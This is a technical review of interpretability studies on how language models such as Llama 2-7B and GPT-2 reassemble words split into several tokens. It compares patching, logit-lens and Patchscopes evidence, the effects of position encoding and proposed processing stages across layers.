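Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in Llama 2-7B on 5,571 naturally split two-token words in Wikipedia articles. They compared the weight that each word's last token gives its first token with the weight that one-token words give the token before them. Split words had significantly higher weights in layers 1 and 2, but lower weights in layer 0 and in layers 3 to 17. The lower weights in layer 0 fit the failure of patching there. After the early peak, attention to the previous fragment fell by up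 to about 90%. This evidence covers words to which the canonicity measure doesn't apply, and it points to the same early layers. But attention weights show only where the heads take information from, not what they copy or whether the model uses it.

For GPT-2, Kamoda and colleagues were able to calculate part of the selection directly from the weights. The input to GPT-2's first layer is the sum of a token embedding *e* and a position embedding *p*, a learned vector that marks where the token is in the text. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score that a head gives an earlier position *j* from the current position *i* is:

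$$s_{ij} = (e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^{\top} + b\,(e_j + p_j)^{\top}$$

The matrix *W* combines the head's query and key weights, and *b* is a constant vector for that head. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. One of them, $e_i W e_j^{\top}$, depends only on which two tokens are involved, so it measures how strongly the head links one token to another. A computer can calculate this term for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

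Besides pairs such as "sap" and "iens", the calculation showed that head 7 links "yo" most strongly to "Tok", and "Einstein" to "Albert". To test this more broadly, Kamoda and colleagues checked whether each head's strongest links were to tokens that often come just before the current one in web text. Head 7 had the highest average AUROC, 0.88, while several heads scored below 0.5. Head 1, for example, links most strongly to earlier copies of the same token, which doesn't help join "Tok" and "yo".

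Two other terms, $p_i W p_j^{\top}$ and $b p_j^{\top}$, depend only on position and together give higher scores to nearby tokens. A "Tok" immediately before "yo" scores highly for both its identity and its position, while a "Tok" 200 tokens earlier benefits only from its identity. In real text, head 7 concentrated on the nearest tokens, as expected from the weights.

This is the most direct explanation of how a head can select the right fragment, but it applies to only one layer of a small 12-layer model. It doesn't cover the value vectors or the feed-forward layer, or explain how attention is reduced when a word needs no assembly. The calculation also doesn't transfer directly to Llama 2-7B, which doesn't add a position vector to the embedding. A suitable attention pattern in the first layer doesn't mean the word is complete there. In two larger versions of GPT-2, Busigin and Pinter found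 that patching the entire residual stream at the last position after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap.

### The feed-forward layer adds the last fragment

In the folder/food pairs, patching the layer 1 attention output closes just 1% of the gap, as expected if that output is nearly the same in both runs. Inserting the attention output from the failed run into the successful one also has little effect, lowering its score only from 0.94 to 0.92. Patching the layer 1 feed-forward output, however, closes 53% of the gap.

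In these results, "fo lder" and "fo od" receive almost the same signal from attention, but the model combines the fragments of only one. The signal therefore cannot merely indicate that assembly has succeeded.

Both patches also change the model's predictions. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token matches the one it predicts for the target word. The target word is the intact version of the pair's successful split.

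| Run | Poor/error pairs, attention patched | Folder/food pairs, feed-forward patched |
|---|---|---|
| Failed split, no patch | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Failed split, patch from an unrelated word | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Failed split, patch from the successful split | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Successful split, no patch | 60.4% | 64.0% |

In both cases, the patch from the successful split closes about 40% of the gap in predictions, which is somewhat less than the effect on canonicity but large for a change to one component at one position. A patch from an unrelated word has almost no effect, so the improvement depends on the particular word and not just on disturbing the failed run.

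The folder/food result alone does not prove that the feed-forward layer combines the fragments. The layer's output for "fo lder" also includes whatever it would add for "lder" after any other fragment, and this could be enough to move "food" towards "folder". A good control would be to patch in the output for "lder" after a different first fragment. The poor/error pairs provide some of the missing evidence because their last fragment is the same, so any difference in feed-forward output must originate in the first fragment. Patching a feed-forward output in these pairs closes up to 28% of the gap, with the largest effect in layer 2. Feed-forward outputs therefore depend on both fragments, as they must if these layers combine them.

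Removing the layer 1 feed-forward output at the last position lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop from removing any one feed-forward output. Removing the layer 0 output causes a similar drop, presumably because that layer prepares the last fragment before information about the first one arrives. Even 0.78 is well above the average for the worst fifth of splits, so the remaining layers can do much of the combining without layer 1's feed-forward output.

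### Removing the word from feed-forward outputs

Kaplan and colleagues studied the same step by applying their logit lens to each feed-forward layer's output instead of the whole residual stream. For misspelt words, the output of at least one layer matched the correctly spelt word in 70% of cases. The match often appeared a few layers earlier than in the residual stream, which suggests that feed-forward layers supply the word and don't just repeat it.

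The paper's introduction says that feed-forward outputs promote the whole word for 85% of words, but the body of the paper describes no experiment with that result. The body reports 85% only as the success rate for reading artificially split words from the residual stream when nothing has been removed. The better-supported figure for feed-forward outputs is therefore 70%, and it applies only to misspelt words.

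The researchers ran an ablation experiment to test whether the model needs these outputs. They took one-token words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est" and split off the ending, as in "eat" and "ing". For each word, they identified the feed-forward outputs at the ending that the lens decoded as the whole word. These came from about 5% of layers on average, or one or two out of 32. When they set those outputs to zero, the success rate for finding the word in the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had little or no effect.

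Some of this drop is built into the method, since removing the outputs that look most like a word should make the residual stream look less like that word. The experiment does show that later layers don't make up for the loss, but it uses the same lens to select the outputs and to measure the result.

A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama 2-7B for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens.

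| Country name | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Intact | 95% |
| Split in two | 88% |
| Split, random feed-forward outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, outputs matching the country's name removed | 41% |

Removing random outputs lowers performance by 14 percentage points, probably because it disrupts the recall of facts. Removing the matching outputs lowers it by 47 points. The 33-point difference is good evidence that the model uses the matching outputs to answer. It's less clear that it uses them only to identify the country. An output that resembles "France" could also contain facts about France, so removing it would impair both identifying the country and recalling facts about it.

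These findings are hard to reconcile with Busigin and Pinter's result that canonicity stayed above 0.93 when they removed the feed-forward output of any single layer after layer 3. Kaplan and colleagues found that feed-forward outputs begin to resemble whole words only around layers 3 and 4. One possible explanation is that different words depend on different layers. Kaplan and colleagues chose which layers to remove for each word separately, while Busigin and Pinter removed the same layer for all words, which might do little damage on average. Another is that the lens misses layer 1's contribution because that layer's output doesn't yet resemble a vocabulary entry. Neither study tested these explanations.

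### Retrieved or composed?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as retrieval, in which the layer detects the combination of "po" and "or" and adds a vector it learned for "poor". Busigin and Pinter describe it as composition, a continuous calculation that turns the fragments into a word without selecting a stored entry. The difference could matter for misspelt words. If the model selects stored entries, a typo might either leave the result unchanged or make retrieval fail completely, whereas the result of a continuous calculation might degrade gradually.

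Busigin and Pinter's main evidence comes from multiplying the layer 1 feed-forward output by factors between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal factor of 1, then declined. They found no step or threshold, and concluded that this rules out discrete retrieval.

That conclusion is too strong, because a simple lookup table would produce the same kind of curve. Suppose that the residual stream is (1, 0), the layer looks up the stored vector (0, 1), and the vector for the intact word is (1, 1). Scaling the stored vector gives these results:

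| Factor | Resulting vector | Similarity to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0.95 |
| 4 | (1, 4) | 0.86 |

The similarity changes smoothly even though the lookup is discrete, because the scaling happens after the layer has selected its output. A more decisive experiment would vary the layer's input. For example, researchers could mix the attention signals from "po" and "err" in different proportions and see whether the output changes gradually or jumps from one word to the other. They would have to examine words individually, since averaging over thousands of words could hide jumps at different points.

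The retrieval account is also less discrete than this objection assumes. It builds on Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who wrote the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each key $k_i$ responds to certain patterns in the input *x*, and the function *f* turns the strength of the match into a weight for the corresponding value $v_i$. In the model studied, *f* gives a weight of zero for a negative match and a weight that grows with the match for a positive one. The model had 16 layers with 4,096 key-value pairs each, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's pairs. In at least about 68% of cases, the top-ranked token for the layer's combined output was not the top-ranked token for any single value. "Retrieval" here means blending hundreds of stored vectors,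 and the blend can change gradually with the input.

The ablations by Kaplan and colleagues don't settle the question either. They show that certain feed-forward outputs are important for the word, but those outputs would be just as important if the layer had composed them. Knowing how much of a word's vector follows from its fragments by a general rule would help tell the two accounts apart.

The simplest rule for combining two fragments is to add their vectors. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested this rule on 3,432 English words in six models. They ran each word's two fragments through the model separately and added the resulting vectors. They then used most of the words to learn a single linear transformation from these sums to the vectors of the intact words, and tested it on 687 others. A test succeeded if the transformed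 sum was closer to the right word's vector than to any other word's.

Addition worked better than multiplication or taking differences, but how well depended on the model. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sums matched whole words well throughout the network. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, they matched well in early layers but less well later. In Llama 3 and 3.1, the match was moderate at the embeddings and disappeared almost immediately. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models either combine fragments nonlinearly or memorize words. When these models processed both fragments together, the sums did match whole words in the middle layers. But attention could already have combined the fragments by then, so this isn't evidence that the models simply add them.

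Addition also worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "hotpot" and "prepared", than for root words, such as "limit". This fits the idea that models use general patterns where they can and learn other words individually. But the fragments in the test often didn't match the meaningful parts, so the difference may have other causes.

Addition also can't explain how a model distinguishes words from nonwords. Swapping the endings of "err or" and "fo od" gives the nonwords "err od" and "fo or". Both pairs contain the same four fragments, so their vectors have the same total:

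$$(\text{err} + \text{or}) + (\text{fo} + \text{od}) = (\text{err} + \text{od}) + (\text{fo} + \text{or})$$

A weighted sum of the fragments therefore can't give both words a higher score than both nonwords. The feed-forward layer can, because it is nonlinear. For example, a neuron could add 1 for "err" and 1 for "or", subtract 1, and replace negative results with zero. It would then output 1 for "error" and 0 if either fragment were missing.

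Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. Nothing in the names "Michael" and "Jordan" reveals that Michael Jordan played basketball, so the model has to rely on stored knowledge. Attention in the first two layers carried information about the first name to the surname's position. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then produced information about the athlete's sport. A simplified model made of these five feed-forward layers could tell baseball, basketball and American football players apart with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names.

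In the first tests, cutting the connections between the feed-forward layers reduced performance, so the layers were building on each other's results. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were also mostly different from those that mattered for eight other facts about him. These results showed that individual neurons do not detect a name and immediately supply all the facts the model has stored about the person.

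The Google DeepMind team then considered whether early layers turn every name, known or not, into a distinctive code that later layers use to look up facts. The early layers did break up the additive structure that makes "Michael Jordan" resemble "Michael Duncan". But even these layers produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, and information about the athlete's sport grew fairly gradually from layer to layer. The team concluded that a weaker version of this idea may be right, though it is hard to test, and that they had mostly failed to work out the full mechanism.

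The result shows that a model can store knowledge about a particular combination of tokens without retrieving it in one step. Names aren't ordinary words, and an athlete's sport is a different kind of information from a word's identity, but the same is probably true of many words. The weights would contain what the model has learned about "po" followed by "or", and several layers would apply it gradually.

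## How many layers assembly takes

In Llama 2-7B, layer 1 does most of the joining when a word is split into two fragments, but many words are split into more. To see how the number of layers needed grows with the number of tokens, Busigin and Pinter split words into two to six tokens and paired words that differ only in the first token, such as "ant ic ipa tion" and "part ic ipa tion". These pairs are the hardest case because the information that distinguishes the two words has to travel the furthest to reach the last position.

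As before, they patched from the successful split of each pair into the failed one, but now they copied the entire residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. If the patch after some layer closes 80% of the gap, the vector there already holds most of what the remaining layers need to produce the right word. Two-token words reach 80% by layer 2, three- and four-token words by layer 5, and six-token words by layer 6, about a fifth of the way through the network.

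A third token therefore adds about three layers, while the next three together add only one. The position of the token that distinguishes two words also matters, because its information arrives sooner the closer it is to the end of the word. In 4,609 pairs of three-token words that differ only in the middle token, the patch closes 80% of the gap by layer 3 instead of layer 5.

### Middle tokens as relays

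Attention can take information from any earlier position in one step, so it isn't obvious why distance should matter. Busigin and Pinter suspected that the middle positions pass information along, and tested this by corrupting them.

In both "part ic ipa tion" and "ant ic ipa tion", the middle tokens are "ic" and "ipa", so the vectors at those positions can differ only because of what attention has brought in from "part" or "ant". Busigin and Pinter replaced the middle vectors in the successful run with those from the failed run, leaving the first and last positions alone. If this lowers canonicity at the last position, that position must have been getting some of its information about the first token through the middle positions.

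In five-token words, corrupting one middle position does damage only within a window of two or three layers, and this window moves about one layer deeper for each position further along the word. The second position matters most at layer 2 in both three-token and five-token words. Information thus moves along the word by roughly one position per layer.

Each extra token adds less than the full layer it would need if this chain were the only route, because information can also skip positions and take several routes at once. Corrupting all the middle positions together lowers canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. The combined effect is 1.4 times the sum of the separate effects in four-token words and 1.6 times in five-token words. When only one middle position is corrupted, the others make up for only part of the loss, but this is enough that testing positions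 one at a time understates what they do together.

A 21% drop in the canonicity score is larger than it sounds, because failed runs don't score zero. With the two-token baselines of 0.43 and 0.95, complete failure would lower the score by only about 55%. If five-token words have similar baselines, corrupting the relays causes more than a third of that drop. The rest of the information presumably comes directly from the first token or arrives before the corruption.

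Kaplan and colleagues found a compatible pattern in naturally split words. In words of two, three or four tokens, the last token attends unusually strongly to the earlier fragments in layers 1 and 2, and much less afterwards. The model therefore doesn't seem to start gathering fragments later for longer words, though it may need more layers to finish.

### Position encoding

Attention does not encode token order by itself, so a model needs another way to represent each token's position. The method it uses is associated with large differences in how many layers assembly takes. Busigin and Pinter compared twelve models from eight families, which together use three methods.

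Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, add position vectors to the token embeddings. These vectors don't directly encode the distance between two tokens, so a head that attends to the previous token has to derive that distance from their position vectors.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead rotates the query and key vectors inside every attention layer, by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position *i*, the score between a query *q* at position *i* and a key *k* at position *j* is:

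$$(R_i q)^{\top}(R_j k) = q^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k$$

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens, so an attention head can give more weight to the previous token at any position in the text.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) is simpler. It subtracts a penalty of $m(i-j)$ from each attention score, where *m* is a fixed number for each head, so the penalty grows with distance. This also gives heads access to relative position, but only as a general preference for nearby tokens.

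The table shows the layer by which patching closes 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
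| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned absolute | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

In Busigin and Pinter's summary, assembly takes 1 to 5 layers in rotary models and 5 to 10 in models with learned positions. All the rotary models assemble two-token words by layer 3. BLOOM, the only ALiBi model, falls between the two groups on two-token words but needs as many layers as the slowest model on four-token words.

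No other property that Busigin and Pinter compared divides the models in the same way. Size, number of layers, training text and tokenizer all vary within the groups and overlap between them. The three Pythia models show this most clearly, since the largest has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet all three assemble words at the same depths. The closest to a controlled comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share their training text and tokenizer. GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, finishes assembly by layer 1, and GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, finishes by layer 5. But GPT-J is also more than four times as large.

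Busigin and Pinter's explanation is that a head with access to relative position can pick out the previous token sharply in layer 1 and copy its information in one step. A model with learned positions first has to identify the previous token, which spreads the copying over several layers. They say they have not tested this. Training two models that differ only in position encoding would test it.

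Some of their other results fit the explanation. When they patched the *first* fragment's position instead of the last, the patch stopped having an effect by layer 1 or 2 in rotary models, but only by layers 5 to 8 in models with learned positions. The delay is therefore already present in the attention step, as the explanation predicts. But Kamoda and colleagues found that the position terms in GPT-2's first layer already favour nearby tokens, so the explanation works only if this early distance information is too imprecise to single out the previous token. BLOOM's slowness on longer words also suggests that how precisely a model can pick out the previous token matters more than whether it uses relative positions, although one model is weak evidence.

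The division is clear when depth is counted in layers, but not when it is measured as a share of the network. GPT-2 XL needs 8 layers to reach the threshold for two-token words, which is a sixth of its 48. Pythia-1B, which uses rotary encoding, needs only 4 layers, but that is a quarter of its 16. Comparing models by relative depth, as interpretability studies often do, could therefore hide the difference altogether.

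### Words given one character at a time

The most extreme way to split a word is into single characters. Models can often answer questions split this way, although their training text rarely was. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated how they do this by giving three models, without retraining, the questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks split into single characters.

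They measured how many of the question's usual tokens can be read from the activations at each layer ℓ:

$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of different tokens in the question's canonical tokenization. To get $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$, Yang and colleagues compared the activation at every character with the input embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues did in their version of the logit lens, and collected the five best matches for each character. If "What is natural gas?" has five canonical tokens and four of them are in this collection, the recovery score is 80%.

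The score is lenient because a token counts even if it turns up at a character in a different word. When Yang and colleagues accepted matches only from a token's own characters, the scores fell slightly and the curves kept their shape. The table shows the highest score in any layer and the accuracy lost compared with normal tokenization, each as a range across the four benchmarks.

| Model | Highest recovery score | Accuracy lost (points) |
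|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1–55.4% | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9–71.2% | 30.8–35.8 |

Gemma recovers most words in its early layers, and they stay readable through the rest of the network. In Llama, about a quarter of the tokens become readable early, and most of the rest only after a sharp rise in the middle to late layers. Recovery in Qwen is also more gradual than in Gemma. The patterns are similar when words are split at random into larger fragments. All three models use rotary encoding, so position encoding alone doesn't determine when a word becomes readable.

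Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models use the recovered words. For each canonical token *t*, they took its output embedding $w_t$ as the direction that stands for the word, and subtracted that direction from the activation *h* at each of the word's characters:

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w_t \rangle\, w_t$$

If $w_t$ has length 1, this removes the component of *h* along the word's direction and leaves the rest unchanged. They did this at every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began late, which suggests that the models use the words early and no longer depend on them in that form afterwards.

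The evidence is weaker than it looks, because starting earlier also means interfering in more layers, and the main experiments don't compare removing the word's direction with removing a random one. Qwen2.5-7B also has separate input and output embeddings, so the direction removed isn't the one the recovery score measures.

A second intervention is more convincing. Yang and colleagues blocked attention among the characters of the same token and left all other attention intact. Accuracy fell greatly when they blocked it from the early layers onwards, and much less when they blocked it only in later layers. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered recovery scores in all three models.

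In one example, given a question about the capital of France split into single characters, a model assigned "Paris" a probability of over 99.9%. When attention was blocked only among the letters of "France", that probability fell to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still gave capital cities as its top answers but could no longer identify the country.

### When recovering the word doesn't help

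Llama-3.2-3B recovers more of the words than Qwen2.5-7B on every benchmark but still loses several times as much accuracy, so the highest recovery score is evidently a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses.

Yang and colleagues' own results suggest that timing matters. In Llama, removing the small early group of words hurts performance a lot, while starting the removal after the later, larger group has appeared does little. Most of Llama's words apparently become readable too late to help it answer the question. Comparisons within model families support this. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, character input lowers Qwen2.5's accuracy by 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Gemma 2's accuracy falls by 33.7 points at 2 billion parameters and 3.5 at 9 billion. In both families, the larger models also recover more words early. But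 larger models are better at most things, so early recovery and accuracy could both improve with size without one causing the other.

The timing of recovery doesn't explain why some model families lose more accuracy than others. Mistral-7B's recovery curve is much like Qwen2.5-7B's, but Mistral-7B loses 58.4 points on ARC-Easy. Its score falls to about 25%, the same as guessing among four options. Size doesn't explain the differences either, since Llama-3.2-3B loses 35.8 points and Qwen2.5-3B loses only 6.7. Yang and colleagues found no single feature of the models' design that explains them.

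Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, answers well even though few of its words are readable. It recovers 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more, and long tokens tend to carry a question's content. Either the model represents these words in a form that doesn't resemble their input embeddings, or it uses information spread over several characters, and the recovery score doesn't measure either.

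A model can therefore form a readable word and still answer incorrectly, and it can sometimes answer correctly without one. The interventions show that the models depend on combining characters early, but not that the result has to resemble a vocabulary entry.

### Three answers for the same model

Studies of Llama 2-7B give different layers for when a word is complete, and their three methods set different conditions for success. Patching points to layers 1 and 2, while Patchscopes works best at layers 5 to 7 and the logit lens near layer 15.

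| Method | What counts as success | What processes the activation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | A late-layer vector close to the intended word | The remaining layers, in the same position |
| Patchscopes | The model writes out the word | The whole network, in a new prompt |
| Logit lens | The word's own entry is the closest in the vocabulary | Nothing |

Patching requires the least of the activation. The 29 layers after layer 2 can still turn the right information into the right word, and they receive the vector in its usual place. The result therefore shows that the information has arrived, but not that the word is already assembled.

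Patchscopes also lets later layers finish assembling the word, but those layers can't access the original fragments. The logit lens has the strictest requirement, because the vector must already resemble the word's vocabulary entry, and nothing in training requires the model to produce such a vector.

The figures also measure different points. Patching gives the first layer to cross a threshold, while Patchscopes and the logit lens give the layer where success peaks. Success starts to climb around layers 3 and 4 with Patchscopes and after layer 4 with the logit lens. Kaplan and colleagues report that most words become readable after three to five layers, while some take up to 15. The peak comes later because it is the layer at which the most words are readable at once, including the slow ones.

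The experiments also used different words. The patching result for layer 2 comes from two-token splits that Busigin and Pinter selected partly because the model reassembles one member of each pair well. The logit lens results come from random splits into two to five fragments, and the Patchscopes results come from words that the tokenizer splits by itself. Words with more tokens need more layers by any method. With patching, four-token words need layer 5, the same layer where Patchscopes works best.

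The studies used different methods, measured at different points and tested different words, which could explain why their results disagree even if the underlying process is the same. How much each difference contributes is unknown, because none of the studies applied all three methods to the same words. The order of the results does make sense. The information appears first, a vector that can stand in for the word elsewhere appears a few layers later, and the closest resemblance to a vocabulary entry appears last.

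### Other languages and newer models

Nearly all the measurements of depth are for English. Busigin and Pinter used only English words, and their largest models have about 7 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues, also using English, found curves of a similar shape in Llama 3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, with the logit lens results peaking in the middle layers in all three.

The widest evidence on other languages comes from Mehta and colleagues, who studied fourteen languages and showed that assembly isn't specific to English. They don't report how many layers it takes in each language. In low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, Qwen3-30B-A3B could never repeat at least a third of the candidate words, and smaller models did much worse. Patchscopes can't be used to measure how many layers assembly takes for words the model never repeats.

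One of their results bears indirectly on depth. A fragment often occurs in several words, so there are several vectors to choose from for a new vocabulary entry. Using the vector from the earliest layer at which decoding worked gave higher reading-comprehension scores than averaging all the vectors (55.0% against 50.1% in Gujarati, and 49.0% against 44.7% in Odia). This would make sense if early layers held the cleanest version of the word in these languages too. But the advantage shrank to one or two points once they filtered out very short entries and favored whole words, and in Burmese it disappeared.

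*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used the logit lens to compare early layers before and after additional training. The training improved word assembly in Arabic and German but made words more fragmented in Chinese. The paper suggests that the model relies more on memorization for Chinese, but this is a guess. The result indicates that assembly depends on how a model has learned each language, so depths measured in English may not apply to other languages.

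Newer models also make assembly harder to measure. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 4-billion-parameter model broke the trend for larger models to decode more units. Mehta and colleagues inspected a sample of its outputs and found that it often began to write out its reasoning instead of repeating the word. It did so at some layer for nearly half of the Gujarati words and 30% of the Odia words, while the 2-billion version never did. Patchscopes depends on the model following a simple instruction, so a model trained to reason at length may fail the test even when it has assembled the word.

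None of these studies measured depth directly in the leading models of late 2026. The Pythia results suggest that size alone makes little difference when a word has only a few fragments, and most current open models use rotary encoding, so a depth of a few layers is a reasonable guess for them. The guess is uncertain because Peng and colleagues found three different patterns of composition across layers in just five model families. Size matters much more for words split into single characters. The gains from small to large versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 suggest that today's larger models would process such words better than most of the models tested in these studies.

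## Word assembly as the first of several processing stages

Measured by patching, the last position of a word in Llama 2-7B holds most of the information it needs by layer 6, even when the word spans six tokens. That leaves 25 more layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed dividing a network's layers into four stages, starting with detokenization. The other three stages work out meaning, turn it into candidates for the next token, and narrow those candidates down. If the proposal is right, the kind of information a probe reads depends on which layer it reads from.

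### The four stages

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Measured signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Embeddings of separate tokens | Words and names | Deleting or moving the first layer ruins predictions; attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Words and names | Meanings that depend on context | Probes for meaning improve, while the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
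| Prediction ensembling | Meanings | Plausible next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and uncertainty falls |
| Residual sharpening | A rough set of candidates | The final probabilities | Neurons that suppress particular tokens take over, and feed-forward outputs grow |

Lad and colleagues looked for these signatures in 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using a million tokens of mixed text. They began with GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, and a 2025 revision added small versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

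### Deleting and swapping layers

The hypothesis came from two simple interventions. Lad and colleagues deleted a layer by letting the residual stream skip it, and swapped two neighbouring layers by running them in reverse order, for example 1-2-4-3-5. They did not retrain the models afterwards.

They measured the damage by counting how often the most likely next token stayed the same, and by calculating the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions:

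$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here *P*(*t*) is the original model's probability for token *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the altered model's. The divergence is zero when *P* and *Q* are equal for every token, and it grows when the altered model assigns low probability to tokens that were likely under the original.

The models kept 72% to 95% of their top predictions after a deletion or swap away from the two ends of the network. Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some middle layers hardly matters. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and the altered models spread their probability thinly over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

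The residual stream may explain why the middle layers are robust to removal. Removing one layer's contribution leaves the others in place, and several layers may contribute to the same result. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) later found that Llama 2-7B was also robust. Of the 31 layers it could test, 21 could be removed one at a time with a rise of less than 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Removing layer 12 caused the smallest rise, 0.22. In Mistral, the layers whose removal raised perplexity least were much deeper, from 23 to 27.

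*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) removed layers one after another from Llama 2-7B, Llama 3-8B and Qwen3-4B, always choosing the one that seemed most redundant. Performance held up while the procedure removed late layers, then collapsed abruptly once it reached the early-to-middle layers. Those layers therefore do necessary work, even though the network usually still functions without any single one of them.

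### What the first layer's collapse shows

Lad and colleagues list the collapse as a signature of detokenization, but they explain it differently. They infer that the first layer extends the embedding, converting each token's vector into the format the rest of the network uses, and that its output depends only on the current token. Assembly begins immediately afterwards. On this account, the collapse would happen even in a text where every word was a single token.

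The interventions on split words in Llama 2-7B fit this well, because layer 0 seemed to prepare the fragments and layer 1 seemed to start joining them.

Some of the best evidence for the extended-embedding view comes from tabular foundation models, which predict missing entries in tables of data. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped their layers one at a time and found that most of these models, too, were highly sensitive to losing the first. The exceptions included TabICL and LimiX-2M, which process their inputs more thoroughly before the first layer. The extended-embedding view predicts these exceptions, because the first layer matters less when earlier processing has already converted the input. Detokenization can't explain the pattern, since these models have no word fragments to join.

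In GPT-2, however, the first layer does more than convert single tokens. Kamoda and colleagues found attention heads in that layer that link fragments such as "sap" and "iens". *First Attentions Last* (2025) removed only the attention part of one layer at a time in two larger GPT-2 models, and perplexity rose far more for the first layer than for any later one. Part of that rise could come from giving the feed-forward layer a kind of input it never received in training, but the claim that the first layer depends only on the current token is still too strong for GPT-2 models.

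Deleting the first layer may also damage a model for a reason unrelated to tokens' meanings. In many models, one early layer produces an enormous vector at the start-of-text marker, and later attention heads rely on it. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such a layer in many models, and the huge values persisted through the deeper layers. Where that layer is the first, deleting it also removes the vector. This cannot fully explain the damage, because in Pythia-410M the main jump in the vector's size comes at layer 5, yet deleting the first layer still wrecks the model.

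The collapse is therefore weak evidence about word assembly. It shows that later layers can't work with raw embeddings, which would be true whether or not the first layer joined any fragments. The case for detokenization as an early stage depends on the experiments with split words.

### Does early attention stay local?

Joining fragments requires attention to nearby tokens, so Lad and colleagues measured how much weight each layer gives to the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Early layers attended strongly to nearby tokens, and this tendency weakened with depth. They also found an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B that seems to specialize in words. In sequences ending with a four-token word, such as "refurbishments", the word's last token attended most strongly to its first. This pattern did not appear in sequences that ended with unrelated tokens.

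Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, object that a falling weight on nearby tokens doesn't by itself show that the model has finished collecting context. Later layers might be gathering information from further away, or from more tokens at once.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why the local share of attention falls. In the middle layers of most models examined, many heads put nearly all their attention weight on the start marker, a pattern called an attention sink. The marker contributes almost nothing to the average that the head copies, so such a head is effectively switched off. Weight on the marker can't go to nearby tokens, so the local share would drop even if no head attended more to distant context.

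Their description of attention in the early layers also seems to differ, since they call it broad and diffuse. Both findings can be true. A head may give nearby tokens more weight and still spread its attention over many, and assembly needs only a few sharply focused heads. In Llama 2-7B, three of the 32 heads in layer 1 carried most of the signal, and an average over the layer would mostly hide this.

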